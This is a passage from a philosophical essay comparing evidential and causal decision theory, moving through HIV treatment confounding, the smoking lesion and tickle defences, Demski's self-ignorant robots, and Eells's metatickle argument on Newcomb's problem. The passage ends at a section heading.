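Real HIV records can show the same pattern as the example. Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal structural models to estimate the causal effect of zidovudine*, studied men in the Multicenter AIDS Cohort Study. Those taking zidovudine, an early HIV drug, died at 3.6 times the rate of those not taking it. Sterne, in *Estimating the causal effect of HAART in the Swiss HIV cohort study*, reports that in the same study, standard adjustment for the men's initial CD4 counts (a measure of the immune cells that HIV destroys) and other factors reduced the ratio to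 2.3, while a marginal structural model reduced it to 0.7 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.6 to 1.0). Such a model gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely given their recorded history, so that treatment in the weighted data no longer depends on that history.

A raw comparison can sometimes point the right way. Edmonds, Yotebieng and colleagues (2011), in *The Effect of Highly Active Antiretroviral Therapy on the Survival of HIV-Infected Children*, followed 790 children in Kinshasa, where those who started HAART had been sicker at the outset. The crude death rate was still lower on treatment, at 3.2 deaths per 100 person-years against 6.0. However, an unadjusted model put the hazard of death for treated children at 1.38 times that of untreated children, though the data were also compatible with no effect or a benefit. Ordinary adjustment gave a ratio of 0.67, and weighting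 gave 0.25. All these estimates assume that nothing unrecorded influenced both treatment and death.

### Which cases to count

Defenders of EDT also answered that Shpitser had chosen a foolish estimate and blamed the theory for it. The doctor needs the probability that this patient will die if this doctor prescribes the drug, and the share of deaths among all treated patients is a poor estimate of that. The doctor should leave out records that aren't relevant to this case, just as anyone would leave out records about hamsters.

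On this view, an agent that treats itself as a random draw from everyone who took the same action commits selection bias. People who throw away expensive things are richer on average than people who don't, but someone who throws away a watch to get evidence of being rich is wrong to assume they resemble those people. They should estimate their chance of being rich from how common wealth is in a better reference class, such as people who acted for similar reasons in similar circumstances.

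It is hard to choose which agents' records to count. The commenter Vaniver considered the options for a smoker in the lesion case. Counting only other agents that follow EDT leaves the smoker with no records, and counting every smoker leads back to the advice not to smoke. The smoker could also count everyone and discard some of the correlations, but EDT doesn't specify which. For example, if smoking protects slightly against cancer, though not enough to make up for the lesion, the smoker should ignore what smoking indicates about the lesion but still consider the protective effect. A person can tell these apart by the names of the variables, so a program that receives unlabelled columns of data can't do the same.

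### Whether the correlation applies to an EDT agent

A stronger reply is that an EDT agent acts only on its preferences and observations, so a lesion that affects neither cannot be correlated with its decision. The records also come from the wrong agents, because the smokers in them must have decided in some way other than naive EDT. If everybody in the lesion case followed EDT naively and nobody knew whether they had the lesion, nobody would smoke, and there would be no smokers to learn the correlation from.

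This makes EDT's calculation circular, because an EDT agent chooses by what its acts indicate, and what they indicate depends on how it chooses. The leaky robot described earlier nearly always sounded the alarm after a hot reading, which made silence a sign that there was no fire, so EDT recommended silence. But if the robot follows this advice, the figures used to reach it no longer apply. Suppose the robot now intends to stay silent, but heat on its processor makes it sound the alarm anyway after 10 per cent of hot readings with a fire and 1 per cent of those without. The chance of fire is then 83 per cent if it sounds the alarm and 30 per cent if it stays silent. With the same losses as before, it expects to lose 17.6 with the alarm and 30.4 without it, so EDT now recommends the alarm, which is again the opposite of what the robot usually does.

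If heat interferes only after the robot decides, the robot can avoid the problem by conditioning on its decision instead of its act, as in the case of the siren's wiring. EDT then agrees with CDT that the robot should decide to sound the alarm. This remedy doesn't work for a lesion that changes what the agent wants, because the lesion acts before the decision.

### The dark bedroom and the cliff

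Vaniver answered the stronger reply with a case about getting out of bed. People are more likely to get up when it is late in the morning, so a critic might say EDT recommends staying in bed to keep it early. EDT's defender replied that people get up because they have looked at the clock. If you have seen the clock, you learn nothing more about the time by getting up, and if you haven't, the time can't be influencing your choice.

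Vaniver therefore removed the clock from the problem. A sleeper goes to bed at the same hour every night and wakes after a random interval in a room with blackout curtains. On past mornings, without knowing the time, the sleeper always went back to sleep after waking before 7 and got up after waking later. The boss's alarm rings at 7, and the sleeper is late for work only if the boss arrives first. If the sleeper conditions on those mornings, staying in bed is proof that the boss is still asleep. EDT therefore recommends staying in bed, while CDT recommends getting up, because staying in bed does not delay the boss.

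These records describe the sleeper's own behaviour, so the sleeper cannot dismiss them as other people's habits. The sleeper also knows that the only input from outside has been darkness, so something else, perhaps the body's own clock, must be carrying information about the time into the decision. The defender protested that postulating a mysterious correlation can turn any ordinary situation into the smoking lesion. One could also say that a sleeper who stops to calculate is no longer the sleeper who used to drift off again. That may well be true, but it is a hypothesis about what caused the old pattern, and EDT's formula does not supply it.

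Vaniver also objected that the reply proves too much. Suppose that everyone who got drunk near a cliff and fell off had decided to drink without using EDT. If following EDT might break the link between smoking and the lesion, it might also break the link between drinking and falling, and an EDT agent would have no reason to stay sober near cliffs. The obvious answer is that alcohol affects balance however the drinker decided to drink. A new way of deciding can remove links between an act and its causes without changing the act's effects. But to use this answer, the agent must know which links are to the act's causes and which are to its effects.

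### Frequencies without arrows

Records do not always show which way a causal link runs. Shpitser pointed out that the graphs a → b → c and a ← b ← c can imply the same probabilities for all three variables. Vaniver's examples have this feature too. Drinking causes falls, which cause deaths, while in the thought experiment a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Suppose that half of people fall and half have the lesion, that drinking and death each match falling in 80 per cent of people, and that smoking and cancer each match the lesion equally often. Under the usual assumptions about such graphs, the two sets of records are then identical apart from their labels.

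| | Drinking and death | Smoking and cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the bad outcome among those who do it | 68% | 68% |
| Chance among those who don't | 32% | 32% |
| Chance if an intervention makes somebody do it | 68% | 50% |
| Chance if an intervention stops somebody doing it | 32% | 50% |

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had made the general point decades earlier in *Causal Laws and Effective Strategies* (1979). She describes a letter from a company that insures college teachers. Its policyholders lived longer on average than people insured elsewhere, but the company admitted that buying a policy would not lengthen her life. Cartwright argues that only causal laws can distinguish effective strategies from useless ones, and that two worlds could share every statistical law but differ in their causal laws. She allows that some sets of probabilities fit only one set of causal laws,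 so records can sometimes identify the causal laws.

On her account, a cause raises the probability of its effect in every group of cases that are alike in all the effect's other causes. So the doctor's reference class should be patients who match in everything else that affects survival. But the doctor must already know something about causes to pick out that class.

A defender of EDT can reply that the two cases differ once the model includes a variable for the agent's own decision. An agent that knew the chance of cancer given its own decision to smoke would indeed not need arrows, but records of other people don't include the agent's own decisions. The agent could run a randomised trial, in which a coin toss determines who smokes and the 68 per cent falls to 50. Otherwise it needs an assumption about what its decision would change.

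### Leaving the computer alone

The problems so far have come from confounders and colliders, and an EDT agent with enough knowledge could choose the right variables to condition on. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, argues that even this sophisticated EDT lacks something that CDT has. In the paper's example, your computer usually works but occasionally freezes, you know nothing about repairs, and there is no repair shop nearby. You should leave it alone because doing so won't change how likely it is to work, and tinkering will make it less likely.

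CDT can accept both reasons, because doing nothing leaves the original causal graph and its probabilities untouched. In EDT, Vassend argues, the natural way to state them is

P(works | leave alone) = P(works) and P(works | tinker) < P(works).

But P(works) is an average of the two conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely you are to do each act. If one of them equals the average and the other is lower, the average must be lower than itself, which is impossible. The proof covers any number of acts. It requires only that some set of probabilities for your acts would fit your other beliefs, even if you don't assign any yourself. Tinkering must have a probability above zero, because if you were certain to leave the computer alone, both statements could be true.

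Suppose the computer freezes about once every three weeks, so it has a 2 in 3 chance of getting through a week. If tinkering would halve that chance, and you think there is a 10 per cent chance that you will tinker, P(works) is 63.3 per cent. Deciding to leave the computer alone raises it to 66.7 per cent. EDT correctly recommends leaving the computer alone, but it treats that decision as good news about whether the computer will work.

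Vassend counts this as a drawback, because you can no longer set your overall estimate equal to the computer's past record. A defender can answer that the record came from weeks without tinkering, so it estimates P(works | leave alone), and someone who might tinker should be slightly less confident. This answer seems right. EDT's description of the choice is odd in this example, but EDT doesn't recommend a bad option.

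Vassend also raises the objection that commenters made to twanvl's post, which is harder to answer. If EDT may take its probabilities from any source, one can set P(cancer | smoking) equal to P(cancer | do(smoking)) and get CDT's verdict on the smoking lesion without mentioning cravings. But if EDT may not use causal assumptions, it cannot in general derive a prescription from HAART records. Shpitser and Vaniver likewise held that a version of EDT that handles confounders properly is CDT under another name.

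They are right that an agent learning from other people's records needs some assumption about which probabilities will carry over to its own act. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* shows that one can state such an assumption as a conditional independence, but it still plays the same role as an arrow in a causal diagram. Whether EDT borrows from CDT by making this assumption depends partly on what causation is. Price and Liu ask whether A's causing B makes it rational to do A in order to get B, or the other way around. If rationality comes first, an agent that works out which correlations still hold when it makes its own choice has worked out what it can cause, and EDT has borrowed nothing.

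CDT and EDT remain different decision rules. CDT always ignores what an act indicates about its causes, while EDT ignores it only when the agent's best estimate for its own case contains no evidential link between the act and those causes. There is no such link for a doctor who prescribes HAART based on the chart alone, so both theories recommend the drug. In Newcomb's problem, the link remains even if the player has a complete and correct causal graph, so the theories still disagree.

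## Knowing one's own desires

The smoker in the lesion case has no sensor that responds to the lesion, but she feels the craving it causes. According to the tickle defence, the craving is already evidence that she has the lesion, so her choice to smoke gives her no further evidence. This is the older form of the argument about the robot's sensor readings, with a felt desire in place of an outside signal.

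### The craving as a reading

The defence has two premises. One is that the common cause affects the act only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and the other is that the agent knows what those beliefs and desires are. If R stands for them, the proof for sensor readings works with R in place of the reading:

P(lesion | smoke, R) = P(lesion | abstain, R) = P(lesion | R).

Suppose half of all people have the lesion, which always causes cancer, and nobody else gets cancer. 90 per cent of people with the lesion have a craving to smoke, as do 10 per cent of people without it. The lesion affects behaviour only through the craving. Whether or not they have the lesion, 90 per cent of people with the craving smoke, as do 10 per cent of people without the craving. Out of 1,000 people, the groups are as follows.

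| | Smokers | Share with the lesion | Abstainers | Share with the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craving | 450 | 90% | 50 | 90% |
| No craving | 50 | 10% | 450 | 10% |
| All | 500 | 82% | 500 | 18% |

In Schwarz's version of the case, a cigarette has a utility of 1 and cancer has a utility of −10. If a smoker uses the bottom row, the evidential expected utility is −7.2 for smoking and −1.8 for abstaining, so she should abstain according to EDT. If she knows that she has a craving, she uses the top row, where smoking comes to −8 and abstaining to −9, so she should smoke according to both EDT and CDT. She already had the bad news from her craving before she made a decision.

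She has to be nearly certain of the craving, but not completely. If she is 80 per cent sure of it, smoking raises her chance of having the lesion to 88 per cent and abstaining lowers it to 35 per cent, so EDT still tells her to abstain. On these figures, EDT recommends smoking only if she is more than about 98.4 per cent sure. If cancer were 100 times as bad as the cigarette is good, she would need to be almost 99.9 per cent sure.

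### Versions of the defence

Brian Skyrms, a causal decision theorist, discussed the argument under the name "tickle defence" in *Causal Necessity* (1980). The fullest early case for it came from Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), which argues that EDT gives the same advice as CDT in all the supposed counterexamples. Eells thinks a player in Newcomb's problem should take both boxes, and that EDT says so too when the player applies it properly. (The demon does not work through the player's cravings, so that extension needs more than the argument above.)

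The 1982 version assumed that the effects of a common cause are independent of each other once that cause is held fixed. In *Common Causes and Decision Theory*, Eells and Sober dropped this assumption and based the defence on premises about what rational deliberation is like, not about causes.

Eells also considered an agent that cannot directly observe its own desires. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) describes his proposal, in which the agent calculates, notices which way it is inclining, treats that inclination as further evidence, and recalculates until nothing changes. Eells held that by then the agent's acts would be evidence only about things it believed they caused. This argument, known as the metatickle defence, still requires some introspection, since the agent has to notice what it is inclined to do.

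Richard Jeffrey had more at stake than most, because his theory is the standard form of EDT. Huttegger (2023) explains in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* that acts have probabilities in Jeffrey's theory, just as states do, which is how an act can be evidence about a state. In 1981 Jeffrey changed the decision rule instead of adding to what the agent knows. Under the new rule, an agent chooses an act that would still look best if it supposed it had finally decided on it. By 1983 he had concluded that the change did not deal with every case.

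Arif Ahmed's *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) returns to the simpler argument but requires less of the agent. She need only know *enough* about her current desires and beliefs that her act gives her no further evidence about the bad outcome. Like Paul Horwich before him, Ahmed also accepts EDT's advice to take one box in Newcomb's problem, so both apply the defence to medical cases but not to Newcomb's problem. This position seems easier to defend than Eells's, since it doesn't require every correlation between act and state to disappear on reflection.

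Huw Price's defence depends least on introspection. Dohrn's *Egan and Agents* sets it out with Price's example of Coco, a chocolate lover who gets migraines. Doctors have discovered that a pre-migrainous state causes both the eating of chocolate and the later migraine, and that chocolate itself does not cause migraine. Since Coco loves chocolate, his only reason to abstain would be to make it less likely that he is in that state. But if he abstains for that reason, then that reason, and not the absence of the state, explains why he abstained. He then belongs to a small group of people who refuse chocolate to avoid bad news, while the doctors' figures come from people who mostly had no such motive. Price concludes that Coco has no usable figure for his own case, so he should ignore the correlation and eat the chocolate.

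This is close to the argument that an EDT agent should not treat itself as a random draw from everyone who performed the same act. Coco has to know only why he would be abstaining, which is usually easier than measuring his craving.

*Egan and Agents* objects that Price's argument removes only half of the correlation. If Coco eats the chocolate, the pre-migrainous state is still a likely explanation of why he found it so tempting. But he cannot infer that he would be healthy if he abstained in order to avoid the news, so he has a good estimate of his chance of being in that state if he eats and must guess the chance if he abstains. Dohrn assigns a migraine a utility of −100 and chocolate a utility of 1, and sets the chance of the pre-migrainous state at 90 per cent if Coco eats and 20 per cent if he does not. Ordinary EDT then values eating at −89 and abstaining at −20. Dohrn proposes that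 Coco use the same probability for both acts, because he knows that his choice makes no difference to his brain. With the average, 55 per cent, eating comes to −54 and abstaining to −55. This is the right answer, but a theory that tells agents to equalise their probabilities whenever an act has no causal influence on a state has adopted most of CDT.

### Causes that bypass desire

All these versions assume that the state can affect the act only through what the agent wants, believes or reasons. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, attacks this assumption with a case from Bas van Fraassen. Two similar prisoners must each decide whether to confess. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both do better if neither confesses. Each expects the other to decide as he does. But either may fail to carry out his decision, and when one slips, the other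 tends to slip in the same direction. A prisoner who knows his own mind perfectly can screen off his decision from the other's, but not his slip, because it does not come from his mind. His act is therefore still evidence about the other prisoner's act, and EDT can still recommend that he not confess.

The same thing can happen to the smoker. Suppose her known desires put her chance of having the lesion at 50 per cent, and she thinks she is as likely to decide to smoke as to decide to abstain. If she decides to smoke, she always does. If she decides to abstain, she absent-mindedly lights up anyway 30 per cent of the time if she has the lesion and 2 per cent if she doesn't. Her chance of having the lesion is then 56 per cent given that she smokes and 42 per cent given that she abstains. With the same utilities as before, her expected utility under EDT is −4.6 for smoking and −4.2 for abstaining,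 so she will decide to abstain if she follows EDT.

To rule out such cases, Eells needed a third premise, which Armendt calls symmetric fallibility. Among agents with the same desires and the same state, those who decide to abstain but slip and smoke must be as common as those who decide to smoke but slip and abstain. The share who smoke then equals the share who decided to. The smoker above violates this condition because all her slips go one way.

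Eells and Sober defended a premise of this kind by arguing that an agent who expects her act to match the state however she deliberates has no use for a theory of rational choice. If she only partly expects this, they held, the theory only partly applies, and EDT does badly only insofar as it doesn't apply. Armendt replied that lopsided slips can leave an act far from inevitable. The smoker carries out a decision to abstain 84 per cent of the time on average. People with much weaker resolve than that still have decisions to make, and it is fair to expect a theory to help them.

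A better way to handle slips in EDT is to evaluate decisions instead of acts, as with the fault in the siren's wiring. The smoker's chance of having the lesion is 50 per cent whichever way she *decides*, so under EDT she should decide to smoke. This works for anything that interferes after the decision, but a cause can also interfere with the reasoning that leads to it.

Commenters on LessWrong discussed such a cause under AlexMennen's post *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon's Problem?* In the problem, King Solomon wants to sleep with another man's wife. Kings who lack charisma are more likely both to do this and to be overthrown, but the affair does not cause the overthrow. AlexMennen offered a tickle defence, arguing that Solomon already has evidence that he lacks charisma, because a charismatic king would not be facing this dilemma. One commenter objected that wanting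 an affair is not the same evidence as having one. Another, benelliott, suggested that charisma might make no difference to temptation and affect only what a king concludes. Charismatic kings would feel tempted but eventually find a reason to hold back, while the others would worry about their thrones until they found a reason not to. Solomon would then learn which kind of king he was only from his conclusion, not from his desires.

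A later commenter replied that this cannot happen to an ideally rational agent, because its conclusions follow from its reasons and not from its charm. The commenter allowed that the public might somehow foresee how a king will reason, and argued that Solomon would then face another version of Newcomb's problem and should leave the woman alone. This reply protects EDT as a theory of ideal agents, but it does not help a king who suspects that his arguments are rationalisations, as the defender's jab about smoking implies they may be.

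Sobel gives an example in which screening off happens too late to help. You are in a cinema and want popcorn, but you are nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. You also believe that the word POPCORN flashes on the screen, too fast to notice, when and only when there is popcorn, and that you are suggestible enough to obey it. So if you find yourself going to the counter, there is probably popcorn.

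Suppose the chance of popcorn is 2 per cent, but 90 per cent given that you go and 1 per cent given that you stay. Going is worth 10 if there is popcorn and −5 if there isn't, and staying is worth −2 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. Under EDT, going has a value of 8.5 and staying has a value just below 0. Under CDT, going has a value of −4.7, which is surely closer to the truth, since wanting popcorn doesn't make it available. Recalculating in Eells's way makes things worse. Because going looks best, you become surer that you will go, and therefore surer that there is popcorn. Once you are almost certain of both, screening off has succeeded, in that your act gives you no further evidence about the popcorn, but you still go when there is probably none.

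In the usual lesion case, smoking is better whether or not the lesion is present, so an agent that reaches screening off gets the right answer even if its estimate of the lesion is badly wrong. In the popcorn case, a bad estimate can lead to the wrong answer. Someone using Price's version of the defence can reply that the 90 per cent does not apply to a person who goes because of a calculation, since the signal did not move that person.

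### Agents who do not know their own minds

David Lewis made the best-known objection to the tickle defence in *Causal Decision Theory* (1981). He granted that the defence might work for a fully rational agent, if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought that a theory of rational choice should also apply to partly rational agents, and we can ask whether EDT recommends the right choices for them. An agent who can't tell whether she has a craving still has to decide whether to smoke, and it still seems that she should.

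Eells was aware of this, and Sobel quotes him as saying that a decision theory should ideally serve "less sophisticated agents" as well. Eells also stresses in the opening chapter of his book that Bayesian decision theory applies to ignorant agents' deliberation as much as to experts', because it judges a choice only by the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent who knows nothing about wine, medicine or the weather can therefore still use the theory. The tickle defence makes an exception for ignorance of oneself, and that exception needs a justification.

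Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter replied to the defence in *Where the Tickle Defense Goes Wrong* (1983). An anthology reprinted the paper in 1985 with a postscript by Jackson on what Eells (1985), in *Causal Decision Theory*, called the metatickle defence. Eells answered in the same volume.

One justification for the exception appears in the thread on Solomon's problem. A commenter imagined God promising Solomon that he will never be overthrown, so that Solomon simply does what he prefers. His preference must therefore already be able to guide his behaviour. If he can't use it to work out whether he is charismatic, he can respond to a piece of information in one situation but not in another. The commenter accepted that real people are sometimes like this, but did not expect a theory of rational behaviour to have to deal with them. On this view, such failures are faults of the agent and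 don't count against EDT.

The argument shows that Solomon is inconsistent, but not that he can correct the inconsistency. A person can't improve their introspection just by deciding to. And if Isaacs and Levinstein are right in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, nobody's introspection is good enough. They take the term "luminous" from Timothy Williamson, who uses it for a condition that an agent can know to hold whenever it does hold. They argue that an agent's credences (degrees of belief), its utilities and the acts open to it are not luminous. Nobody can feel the difference between a credence of 0.523924357 and one of 0.523924358. A more ordinary example is a dieter who thinks she wants to lose weight more than she wants another biscuit, and then watches herself eat it. Experiments would have to establish how far real people fall short, but the argument requires only that they fall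 short somewhere.

This is a disadvantage for every kind of expected utility maximiser, not only followers of EDT. In one example, Jane has a credence of one half that it will rain, but is only half sure that this is her credence. Somebody offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence is *not* one half and loses $1 if it is. She takes the bet because she expects to gain on average, but she is certain to lose because her credence is in fact one half.

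In another example, Jane's credence in rain is either 0.6 or 0.4, and she can't tell which. Two tickets are on sale for 25 cents each. The rain ticket pays $1 if it rains and her credence is low, and the dry ticket pays $1 if it stays dry and her credence is high. If her credence is high, she gives the rain ticket a 30 per cent chance of winning and the dry ticket 20 per cent. She therefore buys the rain ticket, which can win only if her credence is low. If her credence is low, she buys the dry ticket, which can win only if it is high. Either way she loses 25 cents. Her acts do not influence the weather or her credences, and EDT and CDT do equally badly.

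Isaacs and Levinstein propose to repair both theories in the same way. A decision rule already takes the agent's actual credences and utilities as inputs, whether or not the agent knows what they are. So the rule can calculate with

P*(state) = P(state | my actual credences, utilities and available acts),

in place of P(state). They call theories that do this "self-confident". Jane would then refuse the bet about her own credence, though she could not explain why. They imagine building a robot, Hal, that can never be certain of its own credences or utilities. The builder can still program Hal with a self-confident rule, and so give it the benefit of self-knowledge without the knowledge.

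For EDT, this amounts to a tickle defence that doesn't require the agent to feel the tickle. In their version of the smoking case, someone offers Susan a Camel. She knows she would rather smoke any cigarette than none, but not whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. She is sure that people with one of these preferences are more likely to have the cancer-causing condition, but she doesn't know which preference she believes it is. In fact she prefers Camels and thinks Camel-lovers are at greater risk. Smoking the Camel would be evidence that she prefers Camels, so under ordinary EDT she should refuse it. Self-confident EDT takes her actual preference as given, so smoking gives her no further evidence and she should smoke. She can work this out without knowing which brand she prefers, because the same reasoning holds in either case.

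An obvious objection is that such a rule offers no guidance. Jackson wrote in 1991 that a guide to action must be present to the agent's mind in some way, and the self-confident rule depends on facts that may be hidden from the agent. Isaacs and Levinstein answer that ordinary theories have the same problem when agents don't fully know their own minds. If you don't know your credence that it will rain, you can't follow standard advice about bets on rain either. This seems a good answer for Hal, whose builder chooses the rule in advance. It is less useful to a person, who can't rewire her own decision-making and has to reason with whatever she can notice.

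### Robots that do not know what they want

The defender in the fire-alarm thread assumed that robots would always have the knowledge they need, but Abram Demski's post *Smoking Lesion Steelman* describes robots that lack it. Demski agreed that the original lesion case is badly posed for agents that follow EDT, because they would not smoke in it, and he repaired the case by changing what the agents know.

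Each robot has two modules. The epistemic module holds the robot's probabilities, along with its causal beliefs if it follows CDT. The decision module combines these with the robot's utility function to give each act a value. The epistemic module has no access to the utility function and can't observe the decision module at work. So the robot uses its utility function in every choice but can learn about it only by inference from its own acts, with no tickle to reveal its desires beforehand.

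Half of the robots love smoking and half do not. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every robot on it, whether or not it smokes. The robots know this but have not seen the list. The payoffs are as follows.

| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

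A smoke-lover following CDT treats its chance of destruction as 50 per cent whether or not it smokes. Smoking has an expected utility of −40 and abstaining −50, so it smokes. For a robot following EDT, the better act depends on what the other robots do. Demski supposes that every robot occasionally picks an act at random, so that smoking never has probability zero. If smoke-lovers smoked only at random, smoking would not be evidence of destruction, and they would gain 10 by choosing it. But if they all smoked, smoking would mean certain destruction and abstaining would mean safety, so they would stop. They settle at the rate where smoking raises the chance of destruction by 10 percentage points over abstaining, which makes the two acts look equally good.

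If the other robots smoke at random 1 per cent of the time, the smoke-lovers smoke about 1.5 per cent of the time. A robot that smokes then has a 60 per cent chance of being destroyed, and both acts have an expected value of about −50. A commenter derived the general formula and checked it with a simulation. If n is the share of robots that are smoke-lovers, and n is below 90 per cent, smoke-lovers smoke 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²) times as often as the others. Above 90 per cent, they smoke with a probability of 10 − 9/n, which is about 53 per cent when n is 95 per cent.

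So smoke-lovers that follow EDT hardly ever smoke, and the hunter destroys them anyway. Demski adds that a robot would do no better by choosing a policy when first switched on, since it learns nothing more about its utility function after that. Demski admits that this is a bad design, but calls it a plausible extrapolation of the AI systems of the time and a fair model of one kind of human ignorance. Demski also suggests a possible purpose for CDT. An ideal agent could condition on every input to its own decision, and EDT and CDT would then agree. An agent that can't do this needs a substitute, and CDT provides one by cutting the links that the missing inputs would have screened off.

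A commenter replied that the same ignorance can be used to argue against CDT. In the commenter's version, the robots and the hunter remain, but the robots don't mind being destroyed, and smoking gives a smoke-lover pleasure worth 10 followed by a terrible illness worth −100. A smoke-lover should then smoke only if the hunter will arrive before the illness.

| | Destroyed | Not destroyed |
|---|---|---|
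| Smoke-lover smokes | 10 | −90 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | 0 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −100 | −100 |
| Other robot abstains | 0 | 0 |

A smoke-lover following CDT again puts its chance of destruction at 50 per cent. It values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40, so it abstains. But the hunter destroys every smoke-lover, so it would certainly have gained 10 by smoking. A smoke-lover following EDT reasons that only a smoke-lover would ever choose to smoke. If it smokes, it must be a smoke-lover, so the hunter will come and smoking is worth 10.

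EDT's success here is less secure than the reply suggests. If robots sometimes act at random, EDT recommends smoking only when smoke-lovers already smoke at least nine times as often as other robots. If the robots start out smoking only at random, smoking isn't evidence of anything, so EDT values it at −40, as CDT does, and they never begin to smoke by choice. Still, EDT can get this case right, which CDT can't do with these beliefs.

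The commenter blamed both failures on the robots' arithmetic. When a smoke-lover considers that it might be the other kind of robot, it still values the outcomes with a smoke-lover's utilities. If every robot used each kind's own utilities, both kinds would calculate the same result and make the same choice, so smoking would reveal nothing. In the hunter's original case, smoking would have an expected utility of −45.5 and abstaining −50, so every robot would smoke. This fixes the smoke-lovers' mistake, but makes the other robots lose 1 unit of utility by smoking, which they dislike.

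A third commenter defended CDT by changing the story. A magic sword guides good people to heroic deeds, which a good person values at 10, and gives evil people an itch for life, which an evil person values at -100. Nobody knows for certain which kind of person they are. If half the population is evil, it seems sensible to leave the sword alone, as CDT advises. A good person following CDT would pick it up only if more than 90 per cent of people were good. A real person might notice a warm feeling at the thought of heroism and infer that she is good, but the robots have no way of getting that extra information. The example makes CDT's caution look reasonable, but good people who follow EDT still end up better off once they are in the habit of taking the sword.

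Hoping to handle both cases with one rule, Demski suggested first asking what an act would reveal about the robot, and then how much better the act is than the alternative for a robot of that kind. This works for the hunter's original case, but in the reversed case, smoke-lovers following the rule would abstain.

The self-confident rule does better. The decision module already has the utility function, so it can treat the function as one more sensor reading and condition the probability of destruction on it. That probability is 1 for a smoke-lover and 0 for any other robot. A smoke-lover then smokes in both cases, because it compares −90 with −100 in the original case and 10 with 0 in the reversed case. The other robots abstain in both, whether they follow EDT or CDT.

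### Whether ignorance is an excuse

Each theory fails when the robot lacks self-knowledge, but the missing knowledge affects what the robot should do only in the reversed case. There, a smoke-lover should smoke if the hunter is coming and abstain if he isn't, so a robot that follows CDT and doesn't know which will happen may do the wrong thing even though its reasoning is sound. In the original case, a smoke-lover gains 10 by smoking whether or not the hunter is coming. Knowing what it was would not have changed what it should do, so a theory's wrong advice in this case can't be blamed on the missing information.

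A defender of EDT can refuse this way of judging. Isaacs and Levinstein observe in their paper on the ostrich that when we ask how well an act would turn out, it can seem natural to consider only the possibilities in which we perform it. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem reason like this and can cite their winnings, but the smoke-lovers have none to cite. With random choice at 1 per cent, those that follow EDT average about −99.85 and those that follow CDT average nearly −90, and the hunter destroys both groups.

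So Lewis was right that defending EDT by saying "it fails only for agents who lack self-knowledge" concedes a fault in the theory. How serious the fault is depends on who uses the theory. A person who has only half noticed a craving can't become fully aware of it at will, and her ignorance is a good reason for her to prefer CDT in medical cases. A robot's builder can often remove such ignorance by letting the robot's utility function inform its probabilities. But the builder has to design the robot to do this, because a robot can act reliably on a desire even if the part of it that estimates the chance of a fire has no information about that desire.

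## Predictors, copies and Newcomb's problem

The smoke-loving robots could correct their mistake once they had access to their own utility function, because nothing else connected their choices with the hunter's list. Newcomb's problem is harder because the demon's prediction may depend on anything that affects the player's choice, including reasoning she has not yet done. Eells nevertheless argued that a player who knows her own mind well enough will take both boxes, even if she follows EDT.

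### Eells's metatickle argument

The demon can predict well only if something about the player, such as her character or the way she reasons, influences both its prediction and her choice. Eells assumed, as in the basic tickle defence, that this common cause affects a rational player's choice only through her beliefs and desires. He set aside the possibility that it also changes her decision rule, arguing that she would think any such influence too small to matter.

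*Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (Khan, 2023) describes an argument based on what Eells called a metatickle, a full description of the player's beliefs and desires. Once the player knows her metatickle, the common cause makes no further difference to how likely she is to take one box, so her act is no evidence about that cause. If the cause is also the only link between her and the prediction, the metatickle screens off her act from the contents of the blue box, just as a known craving screened off smoking from the lesion.

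The player can discover her metatickle by deliberating, so she need not know it from the start. Suppose she is undecided and believes the demon is right 90 per cent of the time. One box is then worth £900,000 and both are worth £101,000, so she leans towards one box. She notices this and treats it as evidence about what kind of player she is. The demon probably foresaw that such a player would take one box, so she now puts the chance of the million at, say, 90 per cent whatever she goes on to do. One box is still worth £900,000, but both are now worth £901,000, so she starts to lean towards both.

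She notices this leaning too, and it is evidence that the blue box is empty. If the chance of the million falls to 10 per cent whichever she chooses, the expected value is £100,000 for taking the blue box alone and £101,000 for taking both. Taking both is still better, so she has no reason to change her mind again. She now expects the blue box to be empty, but she no longer regards her choice as evidence about it.

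### Predicting the leaning or the act

If the demon predicted the player's final choice, the argument fails at the player's first change of mind. Suppose 1,000 players all start out leaning towards one box, then half take only that box and half switch to taking both. The table shows how many find the million, depending on what the demon predicts with 90 per cent accuracy.

| | 500 players who take one box | 500 players who switch to both |
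|---|---|---|
| Demon predicts the first leaning | 450 | 450 |
| Demon predicts the final act | 450 | 50 |

If the demon predicts leanings, a player who has noticed hers gains £1,000 by switching to both boxes. If it predicts acts, players who switch leave with £101,000 on average, against £900,000 for those who don't. Noticing her leaning does not screen off the act in this second case, because the demon also foresaw which players would switch. In Newcomb's problem the demon is right about what people take, so the second case fits it better. The player could then notice her second leaning, but the demon may also have foreseen what she would do after that.

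Jeffrey turned against his revised decision rule because of a similar problem, van Fraassen's case of two prisoners whose slips in carrying out their decisions tended to match. Sobel doubted the case because it is hard to think of an accident that would stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision only when it also stopped the other. Newcomb's problem doesn't need such a coincidence, because the demon is trying to predict the final act correctly.

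Jeffrey's version of Eells's argument avoids the difficulty by using the player's beliefs and desires at the moment she stops deliberating. Those settle what she does, so the demon could have foreseen nothing more about her choice. In a passage that Huttegger quotes, Jeffrey wrote that a prisoner who knows his own decision already knows nearly as much about the other prisoner's choice as he will after acting. This is true, but it requires the prisoner to know his decision, not only his desires. While the player is still deliberating, each conclusion she might reach is a sign of what the demon foresaw.

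### Whether deliberation leads to two boxes

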